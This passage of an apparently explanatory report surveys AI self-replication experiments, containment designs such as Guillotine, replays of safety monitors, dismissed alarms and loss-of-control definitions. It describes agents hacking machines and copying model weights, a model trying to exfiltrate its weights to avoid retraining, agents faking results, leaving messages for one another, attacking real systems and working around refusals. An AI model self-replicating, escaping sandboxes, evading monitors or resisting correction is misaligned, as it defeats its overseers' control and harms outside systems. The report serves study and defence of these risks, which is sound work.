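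A small difference in income can determine which of the two outcomes occurs. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) put the rent for a chip that can run a capable small model at $1 to $2 an hour. At $1.50 an hour, a copy costs about $1,100 a month. If nobody shut any copies down, a monthly income of $1,320 would give a factor of 1.2, and $990 would give 0.9.

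When there are few copies, luck affects whether their lines survive. If each copy leaves a random number of successors, averaging 1.2 and following a Poisson distribution (the usual model for such counts), a single copy's line has a 69% chance of eventually dying out. For ten copies with independent fates, the chance that all ten lines die out is about 2%.

The factor would fall as customers or vulnerable machines ran out, and rise if the copies became better at avoiding detection. If the factor were 1.2, removing 90% of the copies once would set the population back by only about a year. Keeping the factor below 1 would eventually eliminate the population.

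### The stages of self-replication

To sustain a population of copies, an AI agent must get the model's weights, find computing power, pay for it or steal it, install the model so that it runs, and avoid shutdown. An agent with an independent 50% chance at each of these five stages would complete them all only about 3% of the time.

In most tests, the model has to complete only some of the stages itself. The table compares the conditions in the main experiments with those a leading closed model, whose developer keeps the weights secret, would face if it tried to copy itself.

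| Stage | Fudan University tests, 2024 and 2025 | Palisade Research test, 2026 | A closed model copying itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the weights | In a folder the agent could open | In files the agent could open | On guarded servers |
| Finding computing power | Supplied, with login details where needed | A named machine with one easy flaw | The agent must find it |
| Paying | Free | Free | Needs income or stolen computing |
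| Installing the model | Done by the agent | Done by the agent | May need many specialised chips |
| Avoiding shutdown | Only in separate trials | Not tested | Needed for as long as the copy runs |

### The Fudan University experiments

The first tests to draw wide attention came from Fudan University in Shanghai. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, built agents on two models with published weights, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, each with about 70 billion parameters. They told each agent to replicate itself as a running instance on the local device and then left it alone. The Llama agent succeeded in five of ten trials and the Qwen agent in nine, and neither refused in any trial.

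Each agent started in a folder that held its own weights and program, on a machine powerful enough to run two copies. It had to work out how the parts fitted together and get a second copy running. In three trials the Llama agent never worked out how to do this, and in one failed trial an agent shut down the server running its own model, which also stopped the agent.

The paper also states that the systems could use replication to avoid shutdown. In that trial, the researchers added code that detected a shutdown signal and ordered the agent to replicate before it stopped. The result shows that a person could build an AI system that is hard to switch off, but it is not evidence that the models wanted to survive.

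A larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), tested 32 models. The agent now had to copy itself into a separate environment on the same server, using login details from its instructions, and some of the software it needed was missing. Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once in ten trials. The best two each succeeded in seven, and a model with only 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in three. Models that scored higher on general tests tended to replicate more often. Ten trials give only a rough measure of the success rate, since seven successes are compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 90%.

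OpenAI and Google had reported that stronger models could do only a few of the tasks involved in replication. Pan and colleagues think those companies had failed to bring out their models' full abilities, partly because of the programs that turned the models into agents. That may be right, but gaining access was also easier for the Fudan agents. The researchers had built an imitation login service for them, and the agents did not need to open an account with a real cloud company or pay a bill.

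### RepliBench and the British trend

AISI took the opposite approach with RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark that tests the stages separately. Its 20 task families cover obtaining resources, getting weights out, installing them on new machines and persisting there. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families.

That score overstates how reliable the agent is, because an agent passes a task if any one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a success rate of 7% per attempt is enough for a score of 50%. An agent in the real world might get many attempts at installing software, but a failed attempt at theft could alert its operators. RepliBench also tests each stage separately, so a high score does not mean that an agent could complete the whole process.

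Models have since improved quickly at simplified replication tasks, which AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes among its tests of how well models work alone. According to Air and colleagues, who cite the report, success rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

### Breaking in and copying in one run

In the newest full test, from May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research added a hacking step. They gave an agent one machine and told it to hack a second one, copy a model there and start it. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. They tested four Qwen models, which copied their own weights, and six closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B because they had no access to their own.

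| Model | Weights copied | Success, excluding refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
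| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 27% |

Some models often refused, depending partly on how the researchers described the task. Refusals offer little protection when a model's weights are public, because anyone can train the model not to refuse.

The Claude models improved mainly at the steps that follow the break-in. Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in all 37 runs in which it did not refuse, but produced a working copy in only six of them. Opus 4.6, released three months later, produced one in 29 out of 36. The comparison between closed and open models is less reliable because each closed model did the whole job as one agent, while the open models had to hand the copying to a second agent, and many of their runs failed at that point.

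The researchers also tested whether copies could make further copies. When they ran Qwen3.5-122B from machines that earlier agents had set up, it succeeded against new targets in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals. They then rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on the first. It copied itself to the other three in turn, without human help, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. If each step had the 33% chance of success measured on the first target, all three would succeed about 4% of the time. The run shows that such a chain is possible, but not how reliable it would be.

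Each step took about 54 minutes. If every copy made another at that pace, the population would double slightly faster than Morris's worm did in the example above. But the researchers had prepared each target machine so that it had suitable chips, a single flaw that was easy to exploit and none of the usual defences. The agent had the machine's address, and login details that gave full access to the machine were stored where an intruder could find them, which is rare in practice.

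To meet the spread condition, a copy with a 33% chance of success per target has to attack more than three targets before it is removed, so that it produces more than one successor on average. With a 6% chance, it has to attack at least 17. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, which would leave time for 240 one-hour attempts. They think the hardest part would instead be finding machines that have the right chips and are reachable and easy to break into.

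### Copying a small open model and stealing a large one

None of these tests shows that a leading closed model can take its own weights. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs, but each success produced a working copy of Qwen, which is much weaker than Claude and which anyone can download. The Qwen file was about 119 gigabytes, a seventeenth of the size of a 2-terabyte model. In some runs, agents downloaded the public file from Hugging Face instead of copying it from the first machine.

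To copy itself, an agent running on a closed model would have to break into the developer's guarded servers, move a very large file past the monitoring of outbound traffic, and find enough specialised chips to run it. It could more easily copy only the program that sends requests to the model, but Pan and colleagues do not count this as replication because every such copy stops when the developer shuts down the server.

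In principle, a model that cannot read its weights could train a successor instead. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) tests this idea with tiny models. Each one writes the code that defines its offspring, the code that trains it, and the text it learns from. The first experiments use models with 10,000 to 1.2 million weights, so Qwen3.5-122B is about 100,000 times larger than the largest. Training a leading model this way would need far more computing power than running a stolen copy. But unlike exact copies of a file, models trained this way can differ from their parents, so a population of them could evolve.

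An agent inside an AI company would have fewer stages to complete, because the weights and chips are already there and the company pays for the computing. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses METR's 2026 study of "rogue deployments", in which AI agents would run inside a company without its permission. It suggests that agents might do this because companies train models to solve problems by whatever means they find, and extra computing power helps with almost any problem. Such a deployment could do damage without any files leaving the company, although the company would still own the machines and could switch them off.

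### Whether models try to copy themselves

The evidence on whether AI models will try to copy themselves, as opposed to whether they can, comes mostly from artificial situations. In an experiment cited by Air and colleagues, Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Given an opportunity, the model tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Other researchers have seen models try to copy themselves after the models learned that their operators would replace them.

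Some tests do not mention replication, but their results can be ambiguous. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes one in which an agent must keep an AI service running while an automatic process repeatedly shuts down parts of it. Starting more copies of a model is a normal way to handle heavy demand, so an agent that does this may just be doing its job. It is more worrying if the agent ignores a limit on copies or hides the copies it makes.

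AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at replication in its tests by the end of 2025. The published accounts of the 2026 break-ins do not report any agent copying its own weights. The agents were trying to finish a task, and another copy would rarely have helped. A copy could be more useful to an agent whose goal takes months, because it could continue the work if the original stopped running.

Developers have meanwhile given replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then as a checkpoint, and in 2026 dropped it from its safety thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not delay releases. Models' success rates in replication tests rose over the same period, so a lack of progress cannot explain the change.

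### The rogue-population scenario

In 2024, METR described a scenario of "rogue replication", in which AI agents acquire resources, make copies of themselves and evade shutdown until they form a large population that nobody controls. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger describe a similar idea, a "hidden" AI that has escaped to the internet but does not yet have the power to take over. They add that an AI virus could cause a global disaster without general intelligence, if it were good enough at finding software flaws and deceiving people and reached enough dangerous machines.

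A population of self-copying agents would take more than four years to grow from one copy to 10,000 if it grew by 20% a month, but 13 months if it doubled every month. Running 10,000 copies at $1.50 an hour each would cost about $11 million a month. Whether a population could reach that size depends mainly on hardware, income, detection and competition.

The need for hardware was a strong objection to the idea that AI agents could spread by copying themselves when only very large models could carry out long tasks. The objection is weaker in 2026, since Qwen3.6-27B can break into a simple target and copy itself using one rented chip. Large models are still expensive to run. Air and colleagues price two of the chips that Qwen3.5-122B needs at $5 to $8 an hour. At that rate, a model that needs 16 chips would cost roughly $29,000 to $47,000 a month, though its instances could share the cost if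 they all earned money. A rogue population would thus have to choose between cheap, less capable models and stronger ones that are harder to find hardware for.

It is more doubtful that a rogue copy of a published model could earn an income, because customers can get the same work from a legitimate company for little more than the cost of computing. The copy would also have trouble opening bank accounts and signing contracts. Crime could pay better, but it would draw complaints from victims and investigations by police.

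The incidents of 2026 suggest that agents can get past some of these obstacles. Claude Mythos 5 needed an email address and could not pay for a phone number, so it found a free service. Alibaba's ROME mined cryptocurrency on its developer's chips. Neither agent is known to have covered its own costs. An AI that stole all its computing power would not need an income, but it would depend on poorly defended machines with suitable chips. These are a small share of the machines on the internet.

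Copying an AI model leaves signs that could be detected, such as a large file transfer and heavy use of expensive chips. Ordinary AI work produces the same signs, and the agents in the Palisade experiments varied how they moved files and set up the model, so no single pattern would identify every copy. The two organisations that Anthropic had made contact with by the end of July 2026 had not noticed its models' break-ins, while Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents within days. Well-run companies would therefore probably detect rogue copies, but others might not, so the copies would tend to survive where security is worst.

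Copies would also interfere with one another, as Morris's worms did. The Qwen3.5-122B weights fill most of the memory of two chips, so a second copy would not fit on the same chips, and their owner would probably notice that little capacity was left.

Competition favours the defenders over time. They can use newer models and far more computing power, and can share what they learn from one captured copy, since identical copies have the same weaknesses. A rogue population would have to keep replacing its model to avoid falling behind. However, these advantages protect only the sites that use them. In 1988, some sites left known flaws open even after repairs were available, and an AI could search for such sites continuously.

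Together, the objections make a huge self-supporting population of copies unlikely with the models that Air and colleagues tested. They are less convincing against a small population on neglected machines. The models of late 2026 are also much better at breaking into real systems, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, so the lack of defences in the Palisade test is less reassuring than it was in May.

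A person could remove several of the obstacles by releasing such a system deliberately. A criminal group or a government could supply money, accounts and the first machines, and train a published model not to refuse. Air and colleagues treat this as a separate threat from an AI that acts on its own initiative. The AI would need fewer abilities and no goal of spreading, so this threat will probably come first.

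### What has spread outside tests

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of an AI system copying its own weights from machine to machine and spreading out of control outside a test. Small published models can already do this under favourable conditions, and a quiet copy might go unnoticed, so the absence of reports is only moderate evidence that it has not happened.

Text that influences AI agents can spread much more easily than a model can. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, who created a prompt that worked as a worm. When an AI application read the prompt, it sent the prompt on to other applications, which did the same. The prompt needed no weights or special chips of its own, because each application's existing model processed it. OpenAI's agents also spread ideas and access between instances by leaving notes for one another,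 but every instance still ran on OpenAI's model.

The malicious package that Mythos 5 wrote and published ran on 15 outside systems, but it did not contain the model or install further copies of itself.

The spread condition also applies to prompts. If 50 agents read a message and 3% of them each pass it on to 50 others, each message produces 1.5 successors on average, and the number of messages grows. If a filter blocks half of the messages, the average falls to 0.75 and the spread dies out. The operators of the affected applications can install such a filter without finding every copy of the text, whereas a model running on someone else's computer keeps running until somebody finds it.

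## Proposed containers and monitoring

Researchers were designing containers for advanced AI years before the break-ins of 2026. They foresaw some of the failures that followed, such as flaws in sandbox software and staff ignoring alarms.

### What a container for tests has to do

Developers need to test an AI system before they trust it, but a capable system could do harm during the test. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) describes this difficulty for AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Such a system might tamper with the test, copy itself onto the internet or talk its operators into something dangerous. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy expanded their 2016 paper into fuller advice in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017).

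A test container has to protect the outside world, the test results, the monitoring system and the hardware. Disconnecting the machine from the internet does not protect the last three, because the system could still falsify its results, disable the monitor or hide a program that survives the test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents faked some of the results in their own transcripts.

Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of software flaws and found a critical flaw from the previous two years in every major sandboxing product they checked. They therefore recommend combining different kinds of barrier, so that a flaw in one does not compromise the others. For example, a program in a restricted programming language could run inside a virtual machine on a disconnected computer. Alarms belong in the outer layers, where the system cannot reach them without first breaking through the inner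 layers. An alarm also lets operators shut the system down after a failed escape attempt, before it can build on what it has learned.

### Security against usefulness and realism

The guidelines distinguish three levels of containment by how much inconvenience researchers will accept. Light containment uses ordinary tools such as firewalls and virtual machines. Medium containment adds modest burdens, such as special hardware or live supervision that staff test with drills. Heavy containment is for systems far more intelligent than people, and might allow only a few yes-or-no answers. Babcock and colleagues expect developers in a race to reject heavy containment because it would make them fall behind. They also warn that if a container is too awkward, a researcher will disable part of it to get work done.

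Isolation also makes tests less realistic. AISI left its agents online partly because a test without the internet can underestimate a model. A simulated internet avoids this problem, but it may teach models that what looks real is often fake. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly gave this as its reason for continuing to attack the real internet. Operators who use simulations therefore still need a barrier that works when a model mistakes the real internet for a simulation.

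### Turchin's layers and limited uses

*Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) proposes an AI container modeled on the safety systems of nuclear power plants. A reactor's physical design limits the chain reaction, emergency rods stop it if it speeds up, a concrete building holds in the radiation, and an exclusion zone protects people if the building fails. The equivalents for AI are a design that limits the system's abilities, monitors that shut it down, isolation from the outside world, and measures against a system that has already escaped.

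Turchin wants the layers to be independent, so that they rarely all fail together, but accepts that an agent able to defeat one layer may be able to defeat them all. He thinks many layers could probably contain an AI of roughly human ability, but not one far beyond it. Operators can also remove layers, as AI testers do when they switch off misuse filters. At Chernobyl, according to Turchin, the emergency generators for the cooling system were turned off, and there was no containment building.

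The "treacherous turn" of the title is the moment when an AI starts working against its operators. An AI can't hide its thoughts before it has decided to hide them, so a monitor that reads its reasoning has a brief chance to catch that decision. Turchin thinks this chance could last as little as a millisecond, depending on the system's design.

His most unusual proposal is to ration use of the most capable systems. If each use has a one in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic error, 1,000 uses have about a 90% chance of passing without one. Operators would need fewer uses if they asked the system once to write a simpler program, such as one that searches for drugs, and then ran only that program.

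Current AI use is far from rationed. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 test runs, which would produce about 14 catastrophic errors at a rate of one in 10,000. An agent also makes many decisions in each run. If each of the nearly 1,900 actions in Mythos 5's worst run carried a one in 10,000 risk, that run would have a 17% chance of catastrophe. Rationing could work for an adviser that answers a few important questions, but not for agents that work all day.

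### Guillotine's hardware and software

Mickens and colleagues presented a more detailed design, Guillotine, at a 2025 workshop on operating systems. Guillotine is a hypervisor, a system that controls what other programs on a machine can do, and it has hardware, software, physical and legal layers.

In an ordinary computer, the hypervisor and the program it contains share processor cores. Small changes in timing can reveal to the program what the hypervisor is doing, which is a modern form of Lampson's covert channel. Guillotine gives the model and the hypervisor separate cores and separate memory, with no wiring that would let the model reach the hypervisor's side. The hypervisor's cores can pause the model, read or change its memory, and cut its power. They also prevent the model from adding new code to its memory, so it cannot rewrite itself while running.

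The software layer, a hypervisor, handles the model's contact with everything else. The model cannot directly operate a network card, a disk or a graphics chip. Instead, it leaves a request in a shared area of memory. The hypervisor examines the request, carries it out if it seems reasonable, and can record it. Mickens and colleagues want this software to be simple enough for programmers to prove mathematically that it works as specified. If one of its internal checks fails, the hypervisor restarts with everything disconnected.

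Guillotine also identifies itself to other computers as the host of a potentially dangerous AI. It refuses connections from other Guillotine machines, so that models cannot work together to improve themselves.

### Disconnection, voting and cost

The physical layer lets operators respond in stages. There are six isolation levels.

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Standard | The model works under normal supervision |
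| Probation | The hypervisor restricts what goes in or out, or records more |
| Severed | The model loses all connections, but staff can examine its memory |
| Offline | The power goes off and the cables disconnect, reversibly |
| Decapitation | The system damages the cables, so that people have to replace them |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the hardware |

Seven administrators control the level, and it takes three votes to tighten it and five to loosen it. The software can tighten the level by itself but can never loosen it, and the system goes offline if the software loses contact with the administrators' console. If an AI had a 10% chance of winning over each administrator, independently of the others, it would get five votes about 0.02% of the time. An argument that works on several administrators at once would raise that figure, as with the gatekeepers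 in the AI-box games.

Guillotine would be most useful against a model that attacks the machine it runs on, for example to take its own weights. It would have done less in the incidents of 2026, in which agents did harm through commands that ran on other machines. Guillotine would have passed those commands on unless its misbehaviour detector recognised them, and Mickens and colleagues leave the detector's design to others. Guillotine's ban on direct connections between models would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from leaving messages for one another on a shared server.

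Guillotine requires new processors, extensive software verification, and regular hardware inspections. Mickens and colleagues accept that it would make models more expensive to run but give no figure. They want the law to require its use and to reduce the liability of companies that comply. Their paper reports no prototype or tests, so it is unclear how much Guillotine would slow a model down or whether its parts would work together.

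### A proof that no checker can be perfect

A hypervisor that examines each request has to judge which ones are dangerous. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues proved in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) that no procedure can make this judgement correctly for every program. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the final version in 2021.

The theorem concerns a procedure, Harm(R, D), that takes any program R and any input D. It must always finish, and must correctly answer whether running R on D will harm people. The proof shows that such a procedure could also solve the halting problem, which is to decide for any program whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no procedure can do this for all programs. The proof has four steps:

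1. Suppose that Harm exists.
2. Take any program T with any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, cut off from the world, and then does something harmful if T stops.
3. The new program does harm if T stops, and does none if T runs forever. Harm's answer about the new program therefore reveals whether T stops.
4. Harm would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

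Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, and conclude that nobody can compute whether it is safe to let it act. Even tiny programs can be hard to predict. They mention one with only five internal states that runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops.

### Why restricted programs can still be contained

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), points out that programmers routinely predict some of the consequences of a specific piece of code. They can also write code that is easier to check, and could in principle build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. The theorem rules out only a checker that works for every program.

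*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) similarly concludes that nobody can decide for every possible model whether it is aligned. It proposes that developers instead build a guarantee of alignment into the design, including a rule that the system always stops after a finite number of steps. With such a limit, the undecidability proof no longer applies, because a checker can run the program up to the limit and see what it does. The check is still impractical, because a real system can receive far too many different inputs to try them all.

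Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the reply about restricted programs. They argue that a superintelligence could not be restricted in this way and still be useful against epidemics or poverty, because it would need general programming abilities and information about the whole world. This objection already partly applies to today's agents, because people use them to write and run new programs.

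However, a container can work without predicting what a program will do. If a machine has no connection to the internet, no program on it can send data there, whatever it computes. Alfonseca and colleagues' definition excludes this kind of container because it requires a container to allow every harmless action. An operator can drop that requirement and block anything that is not clearly safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), which extends the theorem to AI agents, implies that this approach will always block some safe programs. It also agrees with earlier work that exact checks are possible for restricted systems with inputs of fixed length. Monitors have to interpret behaviour, so the theorem is a bigger problem for them than for barriers.

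### Rules adopted after the summer of 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI changed their procedures after the break-ins. Anthropic says it follows its own rules, and it asks outside organisations to follow them when they test its unreleased models without the usual misuse filters. The table shows which earlier failure each measure would probably have prevented.

| Measure | Adopted by | Failure it would probably have prevented |
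|---|---|---|
| No internet by default, or none without a stated reason | Anthropic, AISI, and OpenAI for high-risk work | The attacks on GitHub users from AISI's machines |
| Checking the isolation before every test | Anthropic | The four break-ins from machines that Anthropic thought were offline |
| Confirming that tasks are solvable | Anthropic, AISI | The January break-in, after a model had lost its target |
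| Stating limits as instructions | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company |
| Several separate layers of isolation | OpenAI, Anthropic | The escape through OpenAI's software server |
| Live monitoring that can stop a run | All three | Most of the three days of activity at AISI before the alarm |
| Alerting a person, with a duty to pause if in doubt | OpenAI | The week for which OpenAI's run continued after the alert of 27 June |

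No single measure would have stopped every incident. Checking for open connections would not have helped OpenAI, whose sandboxes were offline as planned until agents found a flaw. Anthropic therefore also wants testers to let the model try to escape before the real test, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Testers would tell the model to stop and report if it succeeds. Such a rehearsal might have revealed the flaw in OpenAI's server, though a few attempts could easily miss something that tens of thousands of agents would find.

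Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment. OpenAI had a second layer, but an agent got around it in the July escape. According to OpenAI, the agent took full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox on 9 July and tried to reach the internet. Separate network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through the shared software server instead. OpenAI now puts one layer of network controls around the sandbox and another around the whole cluster. It also isolates, restricts or replaces shared services, and prevents programs from changing their own network limits.

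The three organisations differ in when they allow internet access. AISI wants to keep its tests realistic and is adding finer controls on what its agents can reach. Anthropic will discuss an exception with a tester who can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. OpenAI bans all direct and indirect access for high-risk work but lets some of that work use a service that stores copies of web pages. That service will need particular care, since the software server was also an approved service with a limited purpose.

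Testers can't confirm that a task is solvable if nobody has solved it, but they can always state its limits. Instructions also take the least effort of any measure. Anthropic tells testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that the model has no access, because a false claim gives the model a reason to think a real website is simulated. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and software from its commercial programming product made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. But a model can ignore an instruction, and the reminders Anthropic tested on Mythos 5 lost much of their effect within a few turns.

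### Replaying the monitors

Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught three of the four incidents, leaving out the one from January. Its new live monitor reliably caught the behaviour. This monitor blocks an action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built it after the incidents, so the result does not show how well it would detect something new. The table shows results for monitors that Anthropic had not built for this kind of failure.

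| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse filters, judging actions alone | Over 40% flagged | Over 40% flagged | Over 40% flagged |
| Check in Claude Code, before each action | 66% blocked | 55% blocked | 7% blocked |
| Later review, including the model's reasoning | About 1% flagged | About 50% flagged | Caught |
| Later review, without the reasoning | About 50% flagged | Not reported | Probably missed |

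The misuse filters would have ended every run almost at once, because the instructions described a hacking exercise. They would have ended every legitimate security test for the same reason, so testers cannot simply leave them on.

The check in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, refuses a dangerous action but lets the agent try something else. In a small number of replays, Opus 4.7 usually gave up its attack after a refusal, while Mythos 5 often looked for a way around it. The check blocked little of what the research model did, perhaps because that model's run looked like an ordinary exercise.

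The later review, in which one Claude model reads the transcripts of others, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to treat the attack as allowed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the transcripts, leaving only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions, up from about 1%.

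Removing the reasoning everywhere would not solve the problem, because the review caught the research model only because its reasoning mentioned the harm. Operators could run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate whenever either run raises an alarm. This would have caught all three incidents but would also produce more false alarms.

A monitor that reads reasoning also depends on models continuing to write down what they are considering, which training can undermine. Anthropic tries not to train on a model's written reasoning because this could teach the model to hide its real thoughts, but it discovered that some training runs had done so accidentally. It has since added technical measures to prevent this. It also adapted the live monitor it uses in training to avoid rewarding models for evading the monitor.

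OpenAI's replays were more encouraging. The monitor of written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI also tested a system in which a second model reviews risky actions before they run, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Like the other replays, this one used runs from an incident that the company already understood. In October 2026, outside testers reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents.

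### When people dismiss alarms

Monitoring can fail even when its alerts are correct, because people may not act on them. Babcock and colleagues warned in 2017 that developers might ignore or disable alarms that seemed to go off for no reason. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff correctly identified the cause of an alert but allowed the run to continue. Anthropic's automated monitors correctly flagged some faulty training exercises, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the exercises stayed in use longer than they should have. When Anthropic froze changes to its training exercises in April and examined them, it found problems with more than 10%.

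Reviewers often have good reason to expect a false alarm. If a monitor caught all six harmful runs in Anthropic's July review but also flagged one in every 1,000 harmless runs, staff would receive about 147 alerts, of which only 4% would be real. A reviewer who dismissed every alert would be right 96% of the time but would miss all six harmful runs.

False alarms are a bigger problem in long runs if the monitor judges each action separately. With one false alarm per 1,000 actions, a harmless run of 1,900 actions has an 85% chance of at least one. If every alarm ended the run, testers would finish few long tests and would soon want to switch the monitor off. A monitor that judged whole runs and wrongly ended one in 1,000 would disrupt testing very little.

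The new rules are meant to make stopping the default. Anthropic's live monitor ends the task without waiting for a person, and the company is tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings about training exercises. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds to an alert. Its 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm covers only severe alerts, so it would have applied to the 27 June alert only if OpenAI had classed it as severe.

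People still decide when to restart a halted system. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July because the leaders responsible did not know about the agents' message board. It now plans to specify who must approve a restart. Guillotine would require five of seven administrators to agree, but even requiring all seven would not have helped on 7 July unless someone had told them about the message board, which other employees already knew about.

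## Plans and laws for a system that has got out

When containers and monitors fail, someone has to decide how serious the release is, whom to tell and what to switch off. Planners usually call the worst releases "loss of control". They disagree about what the term covers, which matters because an emergency plan or a legal duty applies only to events that fit its definition.

### What counts as loss of control

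The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, counts an event as loss of control only if AI systems are operating outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts this definition in a framework for responding to such events. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a broader definition, which covers humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model and does not require the loss to be permanent. A bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 is broader still, since it includes any AI system that operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended.

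The attack on Hugging Face would therefore count as a loss of control under the Senate bill, but probably not under the International AI Safety Report's definition, because OpenAI began stopping the runs within hours of tracing them.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed these and other definitions and found no consensus. Some writers reserve the term for AI that is more intelligent than people, while others require only a "sufficiently capable" machine. The review found little help in other industries, since in aviation the term can mean that an aircraft has left its flight path, and in cybersecurity that someone has seen personal data without permission.

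Stix and colleagues propose three degrees, which depend on how much harm an event does and how hard it is to stop:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. The damage stays below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
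- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, for example human extinction.

All the break-ins of 2026 were deviations on this scale. But the scale is hard to use while an incident is under way, because nobody yet knows how long the harm will last. The scanning that OpenAI's staff noticed on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, looked minor. An emergency plan therefore needs a trigger that staff can recognise during an incident.

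### Warning indicators

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has proposed such triggers. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to anticipate attacks. Analysts agree in advance on behaviours that would signal danger, then record each documented case. The seven indicators are:

- scheming, in which a system secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate
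- manipulation of vulnerable users or of operators
- deception
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal that happened to succeed in training
- drift, a gradual loss of alignment while the system is in use.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had found evidence of all seven by February 2026, so a single case can't serve as an alarm. They use six warning levels to distinguish scattered cases from a pattern.

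| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators observed |
| 1 | Cases only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Isolated cases in production, or several research findings on one indicator |
| 3 | Several production cases with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread production cases, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

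The break-ins of 2026 do not fit this scale well. Most began in controlled evaluations, which suggests level 1. But OpenAI's agents took other people's credentials, tried to deceive a scorer and did measurable harm to a real company, which matches much of level 4. It would be better to classify incidents by whether the system affected outsiders than by whether it was in a test or in production, because a test with an open connection is not confined to the laboratory.

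### Detection, escalation and containment

RAND published a broader plan a year before the break-ins. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) divides the response into detection, escalation and containment, and assigns tasks to developers and governments.

| Stage | Developers and researchers | Governments |
|---|---|---|
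| Detection | Standard tests that reliably reveal dangerous abilities | A shared definition and criteria, information sharing, tracking of computing resources |
| Escalation | Clear internal procedures and regular exercises | Possibly mandatory reporting; protection for whistleblowers |
| Containment | Fast, flexible measures prepared in advance; research on new methods | Stronger security for model weights and algorithms |

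Detection depends mainly on developers, who test their models before release and monitor them afterwards, with little independent checking. Somani and colleagues warn that models may behave differently in tests and that nobody may be watching copies of published models. The incidents of 2026 support the first concern and raise another, that developers may overlook evidence they already hold. Anthropic had the records of its January break-in for about seven months before anyone noticed it.

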